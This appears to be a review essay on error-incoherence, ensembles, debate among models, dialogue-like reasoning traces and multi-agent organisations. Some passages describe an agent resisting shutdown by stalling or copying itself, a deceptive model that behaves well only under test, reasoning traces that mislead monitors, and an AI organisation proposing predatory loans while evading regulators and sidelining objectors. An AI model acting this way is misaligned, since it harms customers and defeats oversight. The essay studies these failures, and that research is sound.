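Voting among samples helps most when the right answer is already the most common one and the errors are scattered. If the errors were perfectly correlated, voting would not improve accuracy. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which voting raised accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points without further training. The paper also cites evidence that the gain shrinks as a model's single answers improve.

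Averaging over repeated runs is also harder for agents that act in the world. An operator can collect 32 answers to a science question and discard any of them, but Hägele and colleagues point out that actions often cannot be undone. An assistant that has emailed a customer cannot take the email back and try 31 alternatives, and its next step has to start from what has already happened. Without some way of correcting errors, variance usually builds up over a long task.

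An operator could instead ask for several proposals before each step and carry out the most common one. This reduces random slips, but the proposals chosen at different steps may belong to different plans. For example, most runs might propose moving a company's records to a new server, and at the next step most might propose updating the old copy.

### Whether error-incoherence measures goals

RobertM mainly objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence close to 1, although it almost always does nearly what its developers intended. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question scores 0. He argues that neither score shows whether a system is pursuing a goal.

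The formula supports him, because it compares only runs on the same question. If a model always resists shutdown requests in English and always accepts them in Korean, all of its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0, even though its goal seems to change with the language. Conversely, an agent determined to avoid shutdown might plead on one run, stall on another and copy itself on a third. A measure of how much its answers vary could be high, even though every answer serves the same goal.

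RobertM also says that the paper largely assumes models won't be deceptive, meaning that they won't behave well under observation and pursue other goals later. If a model consistently sought an unwanted outcome during a test, its errors would show up as bias. But a deceptive model that behaved as intended throughout the test would make no errors to divide into bias and variance, so the measure could not detect its other goal.

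One of the paper's authors replied under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* and accepted part of the criticism. The author said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that "coherence" has other relevant meanings that the paper did not study, such as how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single transcript are related. The author also conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. *from drift to hot mess failures variance in long horizon*, a later LessWrong essay, also attributes much of the dispute to the several meanings of "coherence".

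The revisions partly addressed these points. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used the word "incoherence", which the revised paper mostly replaces with "error-incoherence". But the revised paper still concludes that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to be inconsistent in ways that "do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". The measurements show that errors on long tasks vary from run to run, which doesn't establish that the model lacks a stable goal.

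A third critic argues, in *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, that the measure combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an early instruction, fail to look for information it needs, or have values that lead it to the wrong choice. The critic proposes ways to tell these apart. If repeating the instruction just before the decision corrects the behaviour, the agent had lost track of it. If the agent behaves well once it has an explicit way to ask for more information, it had failed to look. Any remaining failures are probably due to faulty values. The critic predicts that lost instructions account for most of the inconsistency in long tasks, but reports no experiments.

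Repeating the instruction would be a useful test of goal coherence, because it could show whether an agent that has drifted from its task still acts on the original goal when reminded. However, a model with faulty values might make the same wrong choice on every run, and that error would count as bias rather than inconsistency.

### What the results show about components

Hägele and colleagues do not give the architecture of Sonnet 4, o3-mini or o4-mini. They used these models through their developers' interfaces and analysed only the outputs. They describe the Qwen3 models as sharing one architecture, but did not compare dense models with mixture-of-experts models or record which experts ran. The study therefore cannot show whether inconsistency comes from a model's components.

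Much of the variation came from sources the experimenters controlled. They ran Qwen3 at a temperature of 0.6 and varied the sample questions in the prompts. Changes of expert may also have contributed.

The small models in the bowl-shaped task provide a better clue. They were standard transformers without experts, trained on a single objective and run at temperature zero, yet their error-incoherence rose with the number of steps. Small errors that carry over from one step to the next are therefore enough to make a system less consistent as a task goes on, even if it has no router or components with competing aims.

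### Ensembles of different models

Averaging a model's answers does not remove its bias. An operator might use several models instead, hoping that they make different mistakes, but this works only to the extent that their errors are independent.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. If each picked at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. Counting only the questions both models got wrong keeps two accurate models from seeming alike just because both are usually right. They found that models' errors were correlated, especially among the more accurate models and those with the same developer or base architecture. They also point out that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, which may be a sound reason for accurate models to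 choose the same ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues also studied this in 2025 and, according to Hägele and colleagues, found that such similarity undermines the use of one model to evaluate another. If the model checking an answer makes the same error as the model that wrote it, its approval is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

More recent work separates the errors that averaging removes from those that remain. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. When one model answered a question repeatedly, the deviations from its average were almost uncorrelated. But the average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83 across questions. A few questions with extreme answers inflated this figure, and more robust methods gave 0.60–0.69. In one test, averaging across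 all 15 models did not reduce the bias at all, whereas it would have reduced the bias by a factor of √15, or about 3.9, if the models' errors had been independent.

A common way to express the loss is as the effective number of independent votes. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, *SynthAVE* (2026) uses

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the earlier example, four runs with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 independent runs, and dividing the variance of 0.12 by 1.6 gives 0.075. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models graded the same items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their grades were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. Adding more judges with the same average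 correlation could not raise the equivalent number of independent votes above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

It is less clear whether choosing models from different developers solves the problem. *SynthAVE* used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges, and found an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Mixing families therefore helped, but the 21 judges still amounted to only about 2.6 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges amounted to 3.5 independent votes, and that model family, prompt style and training seed did not explain most of their shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* also found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families. Similar training text might explain why models from different families share errors,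 but these measurements do not identify the cause.

A correlated ensemble can still outperform every one of its members, as the *SynthAVE* panel of judges did. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When several models were wrong on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a shared mistake often won the vote. The comparison with the best single model is somewhat unfair, since an operator may not know in advance which model that is.

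## Argument between simulated voices in one model's reasoning

Several models can correct one another only where their mistakes differ. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues argue that a single reasoning model can get a similar benefit by writing out an argument with itself. They labelled models' written reasoning on thousands of problems, altered one model's internal activity as it reasoned, and trained small models on a number puzzle.

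### Dialogue in the written working

The 8,262 problems came from six standard tests and ranged from simple logic to graduate-level science. For each problem, every model wrote one *reasoning trace*, the working that comes before the answer. Kim and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. The two models in each pair were built from the same base model, but only R1 and QwQ are reasoning models.

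A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four behaviours in each trace:

- **Questioning:** the trace poses a question and then answers it.
- **Change of perspective:** it moves to a different idea, assumption or approach.
- **Conflict:** it disagrees with or corrects another view, as in "Wait, that can't be right".
- **Reconciliation:** it combines conflicting views into one.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much more likely a reasoning model was to show each behaviour more than once in a trace. They compared models on the same problem and adjusted for trace length.

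| Behaviour | Average count, R1 | Average count, V3 | Adjusted difference, R1 and V3 | Adjusted difference, QwQ and its counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | 6.74 | 3.07 | 0.345 | 0.459 |
| Change of perspective | 3.47 | 1.09 | 0.213 | 0.378 |
| Conflict | 3.19 | 1.50 | 0.012 | 0.293 |
| Reconciliation | 1.97 | 0.61 | 0.191 | 0.344 |

The 0.345 means that R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than V3 to ask and answer more than one question.

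R1's increase in conflict was not statistically significant (p = 0.127). The main text omits it from the list of R1's increases, and the result appears only in a supplementary table. R1 expressed conflict about twice as often as V3, but it also wrote much longer traces, and the difference nearly disappears after adjusting for length. The judge also counted "negative" social roles, which rose by 0.162 in R1, but these include signs of uncertainty as well as disagreement. Conflict is central to the idea of an internal debate, and only QwQ clearly shows more of it than its counterpart.

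Dialogue was generally more common on harder problems. Traces averaged 6.0 conflicts on GPQA's main set of science questions and 0.5 on true-or-false expressions. One exception was a set of logical deduction problems that the judge rated the easiest of all, where traces averaged 3.1 conflicts, close to R1's average for the whole collection.

### How the judge identified voices

The judge also divided each trace into voices, filled in a short personality questionnaire for each voice and described that voice's expertise. In R1's trace on a chemistry problem, it found five voices, including a planner, an expert who recalls similar reactions and a critical verifier. R1's voices differed from one another more than V3's did in traits such as neuroticism and agreeableness, but less in conscientiousness.

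The judge's instructions make it easy to find several voices. They list "but", "wait" and "actually" as signs of a new voice, along with any move from setting up a problem to calculating or checking. A student who writes down an equation, solves it and adds "wait, let me check" could count as three voices.

Kim and colleagues checked the judge on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check could not measure how often the judge finds several voices in one person's writing. Running the judge on mathematicians' private notes would test this.

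### Which behaviours go with correct answers

A further analysis estimated how much of the reasoning models' higher accuracy goes with each behaviour. It used the 7,738 problems whose answers were easy to score. For four of the behaviours, multiplying the extra instances per trace by the change in accuracy per instance gives:

| Behaviour | Extra instances in reasoning models | Accuracy per instance, in percentage points | Product |
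|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | 4.0 | +0.9 | +3.6 |
| Change of perspective | 3.3 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Conflict | 2.8 | −0.6 | −1.7 |
| Positive roles, mostly agreement | 4.0 | +2.0 | +8.0 |

With the other behaviours held constant, conflict and changes of perspective are associated with slightly lower accuracy. Agreement, in passages such as "Yes, that makes sense", is associated with the largest gain. This fits poorly with the view that debate makes the models more accurate, although the analysis cannot establish causation. Agreement may be a result of success, since a model is likely to write "yes, that works" just after finding a solution that checks out. Objections may likewise become more frequent because the model is already having difficulty.

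The published totals are inconsistent. The text gives the reasoning models' overall advantage as 0.26, but the parts it lists add up to only 0.14. The text gives the part that the measured behaviours leave unexplained as 0.06, while the full table gives 0.253. The paper also attributes more than 20% of the advantage to social behaviours. That fits the table's figure, since 0.08 out of 0.33 is 24%, and it would leave about three quarters of the advantage unexplained.

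### Adding surprise to a model's activity

For their second experiment, Kim and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model trained on R1's outputs. A sparse autoencoder had split the activity in one of the model's middle layers into 32,768 features. They chose feature 30939, which responds to words such as "Oh!". Another language model summarised the feature as a marker of surprise, realisation or acknowledgement, and about 66% of the passages that activated it were conversational.

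At every token, they added the feature's direction to the layer's activity:

h′ = h + s · d

Here h is the original vector, d is the feature's direction and s is the strength. They tested the model on 1,024 Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

The model solved 27.1% of the puzzles without the addition, 54.8% at a strength of +10 and 23.8% at −10. Strengths of +15 and −15 reduced accuracy, so Kim and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. At +10, all four conversational behaviours became more frequent, even after adjusting for length. The model also checked its results against the target about six more times per trace.

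This is better evidence of cause than the labelled traces, because the experimenters intervened and accuracy doubled. It is less clear that dialogue caused the gain. Kim and colleagues also tried 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones. The conversational features improved accuracy by only 4.2 percentage points more than the others, compared with the 27.7-point gain from feature 30939. Conversational style in general therefore seems to matter much less than this particular feature.

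A simpler explanation is that surprise makes the model try again. In the published example, the unmodified model made one short attempt, used numbers that were not in the puzzle and gave a wrong answer. With the feature added, it wrote "Wait" repeatedly, tried many combinations and eventually found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75. Trying more combinations helps in Countdown, and Kim and colleagues did not adjust the accuracy figures for the length of the trace. A fairer comparison would give the unmodified model the same number of attempts.

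The addition also activated a wider range of features that a judge had classed as related to personality or expertise. Some of these classifications are doubtful. One of the personality features responds to words about gambling and casinos, and many of the expertise features respond to numbers and equations, which appear more often when a model tries more sums. A wider range of active features does not show that the model is simulating more voices.

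### Training on dialogue and monologue

In the third experiment, Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, on Countdown for 250 steps. The reward was

reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × correct format

where accuracy and format each scored 1 or 0. Nothing in the reward favoured dialogue. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and questioning and conflict became more common. Changes of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation stayed rare throughout.

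By step 120, the judge found two voices in an example trace, one trying combinations and one commenting on progress. Kim and colleagues take the word "we" as a sign that the voices recognise themselves as a group. But mathematicians also use "we" when they write alone, and the word appears in the single-voice examples that Kim and colleagues prepared for training. The supposed division of labour did not work very well in this trace. The model tried 56 − 66 + 3 + 44, got 37, and later got the same result by trying the same numbers in a different order. It finally suggested that the puzzle might be impossible.

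The next experiment tested whether training on dialogue helps. Before reinforcement learning, some models learned from 500 solutions written as conversations between two, three or four characters, and others learned from single-voice solutions to the same problems. Every solution in both sets had a correct final answer.

| Model and training step | Accuracy after dialogue | Accuracy after monologue |
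|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

Dialogue gave the models a faster start, but it is unclear whether the advantage lasts, because the main text reports higher final accuracy after dialogue while a figure caption reports that both groups eventually converged.

The two sets of solutions also differ in more than the number of speakers. The prompt for writing the dialogues mentioned that disagreement can help. In one published dialogue, a character wrongly rejects a pair of numbers and another corrects the mistake, while the monologue on the same problem goes straight to the answer. The dialogues may have helped because they show how to recover from an error. A monologue could show this too, so the dialogues still need to be compared with monologues that contain the same mistakes and corrections.

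Practice with Countdown dialogues also sped up later training on judging whether political claims were true. In this experiment, Kim and colleagues compared the models only with ones that had no preparation, so single-voice practice might have helped as much.

### Making the dialogue explicit

*DialogueReason*, by Shu, Huang and colleagues, describes QwQ-32B's traces in almost the opposite way, as monologues that lack both variety and coherence. It treats each repeated "Wait" as a sign of wandering attention. The two papers describe the same model's writing differently, which suggests that the number of voices in a trace depends heavily on how a voice is defined.

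To remedy this, they trained models to write an explicit dialogue, rewarding them for correct answers. They trained one model from QwQ and another from the base model Qwen2.5-32B. For each question, the Qwen-based model sets a scene, introduces characters with suitable expertise and has them discuss the problem until they agree. In one example, it placed a question in a "Quantum Café", then moved to a "Theoretical Physics Hall" with new characters for the next question. In the QwQ-based model's dialogues, each character's speech still reads more like a monologue.

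To compare QwQ with the dialogue model trained from it, Shu and colleagues put between one and ten unrelated questions into a single prompt. They used mathematics problems from MATH-500 and the harder AIME competition, and science questions from GPQA:

| Test | QwQ, one question | Dialogue model, one question | QwQ, ten questions | Dialogue model, ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.6% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 91.5% |
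| AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 73.1% | 26.7% | 37.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 65.9% | 63.1% | 45.7% | 52.2% |

The dialogue model was slightly worse on single questions and better when given ten at once. Some of QwQ's failures on these longer prompts resemble losing a goal partway through a task. Given five questions, it once reasoned only about the first. In another case it worked briefly on every question but kept moving on before it had solved any of them.

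The dialogue format may help simply by keeping the questions apart, in which case numbered headings might work as well as characters. The dialogue model had also received training that QwQ had not. Training QwQ on ordinary monologues for the same length of time would show how much of the difference between the two models comes from the dialogue.

### Whether the voices correspond to experts

The comparisons in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* show that a mixture-of-experts design is neither necessary nor sufficient for reasoning that reads like a dialogue. R1 and V3 are mixture-of-experts models with the same arrangement of experts, yet R1's traces contain far more of the labelled behaviours. QwQ-32B, a dense model with no experts to switch between, showed a larger increase than R1 in all four behaviours. The models in the steering and training experiments were also dense.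 These results count against the idea that one of R1's experts writes as the planner and another as the critic.

Some research links experts to words that mark a change of direction. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) examined a feature in R1 that responds to "Wait" and to words such as "probably" and "attempt". The router sent most of these tokens to a small set of experts. *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (2025) looked for experts that are unusually active at the markers that open and close a model's reasoning, and called them "cognitive experts".

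An expert that often runs on "Wait" may contribute to several voices rather than represent a single critic. In R1's chemistry trace, the judge recorded conflict in the passages of at least four of the five voices, so an expert that specialises in expressions of doubt would be active in several of them. Researchers have found similarly narrow specialities elsewhere in language models. A single sentence from one voice also draws on many experts, because routing changes from token to token.

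A few searches found no study linking the voices labelled in a model's reasoning to particular experts, though one may exist. A researcher could record which experts process each token in R1's traces and test whether the voice label predicts them better than the token, the subject and the position in the text do. If it does, the researcher could suppress the experts linked to one voice and see whether that voice disappears while the others continue.

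### Accuracy and stable goals

Having an objective of their own is the one criterion for a sub-policy, out of three, that the voices may not meet, and these experiments give no good evidence that they do. In the Countdown experiment, the whole trace earned a single reward, so the character that objected to a sum got nothing extra for winning the argument. Both characters were trying to reach the same target number but disagreed about how to reach it.

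Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on problems with known answers, which reveals little about goals. In the main comparison, each model answered each problem only once, so the data cannot show whether the debates end the same way on repeated runs. Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning tends to go with more error-incoherence, so a long debate does not guarantee a consistent outcome.

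To study goals, researchers would need decisions in which the voices express conflicting goals. For example, a coding assistant's trace might contain one passage in favour of deleting old files and another in favour of asking first. If the assistant asked first whenever the prompt mentioned a test but otherwise deleted files without asking, it would lack goal coherence, however good the arguments in its trace were. If it always asked first, it could be coherent despite the disagreement.

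### Whether the written argument settles the answer

A trace may read like a deliberation and still have little influence on the answer. *What People Almost Did* (2026), which is about using language models to simulate people, cites work from 2020 to 2023 reporting that models can write fluent reasoning that plays no part in causing their answers, but justifies them afterwards and omits what influenced them. Because this work predates R1 and QwQ, it gives a reason to doubt their traces but does not show how often they do the same.

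Kim and colleagues added the surprise feature at every token, so their steering experiment cannot distinguish any direct effect on the answer from an effect through the text. One way to separate them is to give the unmodified model the text of a reasoning trace written with the feature added. If it answered equally well, the text would be enough to explain the improvement.

In Countdown, the written working probably does matter. The successful trace contained the solution before the model repeated it as the answer, and a small model would struggle to search through so many combinations without writing them down. This suggests that the calculations matter, but the model could write them without any exchange between voices. Removing the objections from a trace while keeping the calculations would test whether the argument adds anything.

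A model might favour one option on a multiple-choice question before it writes any reasoning. Researchers could interrupt the reasoning trace at several points and ask for an answer each time. If the answer never changed, the later debate probably had no effect on it. They could also rewrite the trace so that the losing side wins, and check whether the answer changes to match. The result would matter to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. If the coding assistant deletes the files whichever side wins the written argument, a trace that concludes it should ask first will falsely reassure its operator.

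## Several models that vote, confer or take turns

The effect of argument is easier to test with separate models than within a single model's reasoning, where it is hard to remove the argument and leave everything else in place. The experimenter keeps the separate models from reading one another's answers, takes a vote, and checks whether the result is worse. Most researchers who have made this comparison used small open models and questions with known answers.

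### One round of debate

Most debates between models follow a procedure that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023:

1. Several models, often copies of the same one, answer a question independently.
2. Each model receives the question again with the others' answers and reasoning, and either keeps its answer or changes it.
3. The models repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds, and the majority answer after the last round wins.

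Suppose three copies of a model work out 3 + 4 × 2 and answer 11, 14 and 11. The second copy then reads the others' working, corrects its mistake of adding before multiplying, and changes its answer to 11. The debate has corrected a mistake but hasn't changed the majority answer, which was already 11. If two copies had started with 14, the same correction would have changed the majority answer. But the copy with the right answer might instead have switched to 14 to agree with the other two.

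*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separates the effect of voting from the effect of debate. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven tests, which covered subjects including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and everyday reasoning. The study compared a majority vote on the copies' first answers with three debate designs, each run with two, three and five rounds.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
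|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best of the nine debates | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote without debate | **76.9%** | **72.4%** |

The vote won even though it needed five answers per question and two rounds of debate need fifteen. Picking the best of nine debates after seeing the scores also gave debate an advantage.

Qwen's result depends heavily on two tests, arithmetic and GSM8K, where the vote scored 99% and 94% and the best debate scored 76% and 89%. On the other five tests, that debate was slightly ahead, averaging 70.3% to the vote's 69.1%. Llama still did better with the vote on those five. The worst design had a central agent read all the answers and write a new one. With two rounds, it reduced Qwen's arithmetic score to 43%, about half the score of a single answer.

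### Why reading other answers adds so little

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simplified account of how agents change their answers. Each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to that answer's tally. In each round of debate, the agent adds one to an answer's tally for every agent, including itself, that has just given that answer.

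Suppose five agents each start with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five answer correctly, and adding their answers to each tally gives 6 and 4, which keeps the probability at 0.6. If four agents are right, it rises to 0.7, and if only two are right, it falls to 0.5. The possible gains and losses balance, so the expected probability after the next step equals the present one. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*.

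If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote without any exchange is right 68% of the time. After one round of debate, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but they now share the same tallies and tend to make the same mistakes, so the majority is right 67% of the time. In this account, the debate creates the kind of correlated error that limits any ensemble.

The martingale model of debate assumes that agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them, so it leaves out what debate is supposed to contribute. An agent that could recognise a good argument would move toward the right answer on average. But Choi and colleagues found that agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts.

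They also tested debates that favour right answers. When agents that had found the right answer were not allowed to change it, Qwen's average accuracy over five rounds rose to about 83%. This shows how much a debate could gain by preserving correct answers, but it requires the answer key. Two practical versions used the majority's answer instead. In one, an agent kept its answer if it matched the majority's. In the other, an agent adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised accuracy in the two-round debate from about 73% to 76%, still just below the plain vote.

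### Comparisons with equal numbers of answers

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, September 2026) reports a larger test of debate against voting, using 23 open models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. Both methods used nine answers from the same model. In the debate, three copies of the model each answered in three rounds, while the vote was among nine independent answers.

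| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate and voting differed significantly only on CommonsenseQA, where voting was better. The debates took 1.6 times as long and processed 3.4 times as many tokens, mainly because every agent had to reread the others' answers in each round.

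The agents did correct one another. Ferreira and colleagues report that 7.6% of agents' answers changed from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong, which does not fit a strict martingale. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams made up of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% after one round to 87.2% after two, then stayed level through five. An exchange can therefore improve individual answers, but a vote gives about the same gain with less computation.

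Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that could affect other comparisons. Some models wrote such long reasoning that the debate transcript reached the server's text limit. The models then returned blank answers, which the scoring program counted as wrong. In one comparison, debate trailed voting by 1.84 percentage points before the researchers corrected this and by 0.06 afterwards.

Reading other answers can also lead a model to give up a correct one. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave teams of ten identical models difficult mathematics and science questions, and compared debate with having each model reconsider its own answer alone. Debate used between 2.1 and 3.4 times as many tokens and was never more accurate. In the worst case, models adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time. The share of questions that the final vote got right was up to 32.3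 percentage points lower than the share for which at least one model had produced the correct answer. Conformity was already high when each model saw only two others. However, the models read one another's reasoning shortened to about 140 tokens, so some arguments may have lost their decisive step.

A few results favour debate by small margins. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate did slightly better than voting on average, with most of its wins offset by losses. *HCP-MAD* (2026) combines the votes of debaters and independent agents, giving extra weight to agents that contribute more. It scored 54.04% on the GPQA science questions, against 52.53% for a simple majority vote. The percentages are consistent with GPQA's 198-question Diamond subset, where the difference would be three questions.

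None of these tests shows how the strongest current models would perform. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models partly because a model that already answers nearly everything correctly leaves debate nothing to improve. Their results hint that model size may matter. When copies of their largest model, Llama-4-Scout, debated in very different assigned characters, they scored 87% on MMLU and 91% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 83% and 89% for the vote.

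### Mixing different models

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) arranges different models in layers. Each model reads every answer from the previous layer and writes a new one. This has little in common with a mixture-of-experts layer, despite the similar name, because the components of a mixture-of-experts layer don't exchange text. A mixture of open models won 65.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni.

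Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, asked whether the gain came from having different models or simply from having several answers to combine. In their version, six answers go to one more model, the aggregator, which writes the final answer. They kept the aggregator the same and changed only where the six answers came from:

| Source of the answers | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
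|---|---|
| Strongest model alone, one answer | 53.1% |
| Six different models, one answer each | 59.1% |
| Strongest model, six answers | **65.7%** |

The six models had an average win rate of only 37.3% on their own, so adding variety meant including much weaker answers. In more than 200 experiments, Li and colleagues found that better answers and more varied answers both improved the result, but quality had the larger effect on all three tests in their analysis.

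Mixing can still help when the models are about equally good, or when nobody knows which one suits the question. Li and colleagues combined a general model, a mathematics model and a programming model, and tested them on general knowledge, mathematics and code. Choosing the best model for each subject and combining six of its answers gave an average score of 62.7%. Without knowing the subject, the best all-round model scored 59.7% and the best mixture scored 60.0%. Much of the advantage of using one model depended on choosing the right one for each subject, which is what a router does.

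The 2026 results support a similar conclusion for votes. Ferreira and colleagues assembled 80 teams of three different models and compared a debate with a vote among nine answers from the same three models. Voting scored 89.4% and debate 88.4%. Teams of strong models averaged 93.7% in debate and teams of weak ones 75.6%, with mixed teams in between. But on knowledge questions, combining models helped some weaker teams beat their best member by at least ten percentage points, and voting without debate produced an even larger gain in those cases.

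Giving copies of one model different characters worked less well. Three nearly identical characters reduced accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on GSM8K and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA, compared with a debate without characters. Very different characters did less harm. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that playing any role uses up capacity that a small model needs to answer the question.

### An organisation of copies

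In all these tests, the components share the aim of finding the right answer. Many real tasks also limit how the aim can be achieved, and a group may handle those limits differently from a single model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, compared groups with single models on 12 tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one.

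Shen and colleagues gave a simulated consultancy ten tasks. Each task asked for a business proposal and was based on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. The agents were copies of one model with different roles. Managers oversaw the work, specialists analysed matters such as cost, and interns did single jobs such as searching the web. The agents exchanged emails with others on their contact lists, and a communication director wrote the proposal. A single agent given the same tasks had to imagine a discussion among these roles before writing its own proposal.

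The other two tasks went to a software team, where a project manager divided the work among programmers who approved one another's code. One was to recommend news articles that would attract many views, from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views than true ones. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

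Language models graded each consultancy proposal for business value and for agreement with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. For the software, Shen and colleagues ran the finished programs and measured views, false stories, costs and missed cases of sepsis. They converted all the results to a scale from 0 to 1.

Shen and colleagues describe a consultancy task in which a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single copy of Claude Opus 4.1 declined to target the most profitable customers, on the grounds that this was predatory lending, and proposed a programme to improve customers' finances instead. The multi-agent organisation proposed finding customers in low-income areas, offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, and taking steps to reduce attention from regulators. The single agent scored 0.1 for business and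 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 and 0.35.

### How the constraint gets lost

Shen and colleagues identified two mechanisms in the transcripts. One is the division of labour. An agent that only has to project revenue or search the web can do its part without considering how the whole proposal would affect customers. An ethical limit tends to disappear unless the manager writes it into the instructions for each part. In the news task, for example, the single agent's code combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 runs, while the team's code relied on a language model's predictions without explicit safeguards in 37 of 50.

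The other mechanism was that objections had no effect. Some agents in the consultancy raised ethical concerns by email, but other agents ignored the concerns and left the objectors out of later messages. In one run of the news task, a programmer proposed a strategy that would maximise false stories. The colleague whose approval was needed had already written a more balanced program, but approved the proposal.

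A group that can proceed without its objectors may take on most tasks even if each member would refuse most of them. As a simplified case, suppose six agents decide independently, and each would refuse a task 70% of the time when working alone. All six refuse in only 0.7⁶ = 12% of cases. In the other 88%, at least one agent is willing to start, and if the others cannot stop it, the organisation produces a proposal, even though no agent has changed its standards. The objectors in this consultancy could complain but, unlike members of the committee with vetoes discussed earlier, could not block anything.

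Refusals explain only about 22% of the measured difference in ethics scores. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the original seven-point scale. When Shen and colleagues excluded every refusal, single agents still scored 2.27 points higher because the multi-agent proposals themselves were worse.

The organisation coordinated well enough to pursue the client's profit effectively, but it did not reliably keep to a constraint that the same model usually respected when working alone. This happened without any conflict of goals, since the agents were copies of one model working toward a common goal. Both mechanisms appear in the transcripts, but reading transcripts cannot establish how much of the gap each one caused. Shen and colleagues also report that simply adding reviews did not close the gap.

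### How general the gap is

The size of the gap depends strongly on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model whose developers had tested it specifically for safety when acting as an agent:

| Organisation's score minus single agent's | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
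| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

The gap between a single model and an organisation almost disappeared in two settings. On the news task, Opus 4.5 scored higher for ethics both alone and in an organisation, but the gap remained. Better behaviour in a single model can therefore carry over to a group, though it did not do so reliably.

Two OpenAI models did not show the general pattern. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both as a single agent and in an organisation, so there was little room for the organisation to score lower. GPT-5-Mini often failed to send emails in the right format, and its organisations did worse on business goals than a single agent.

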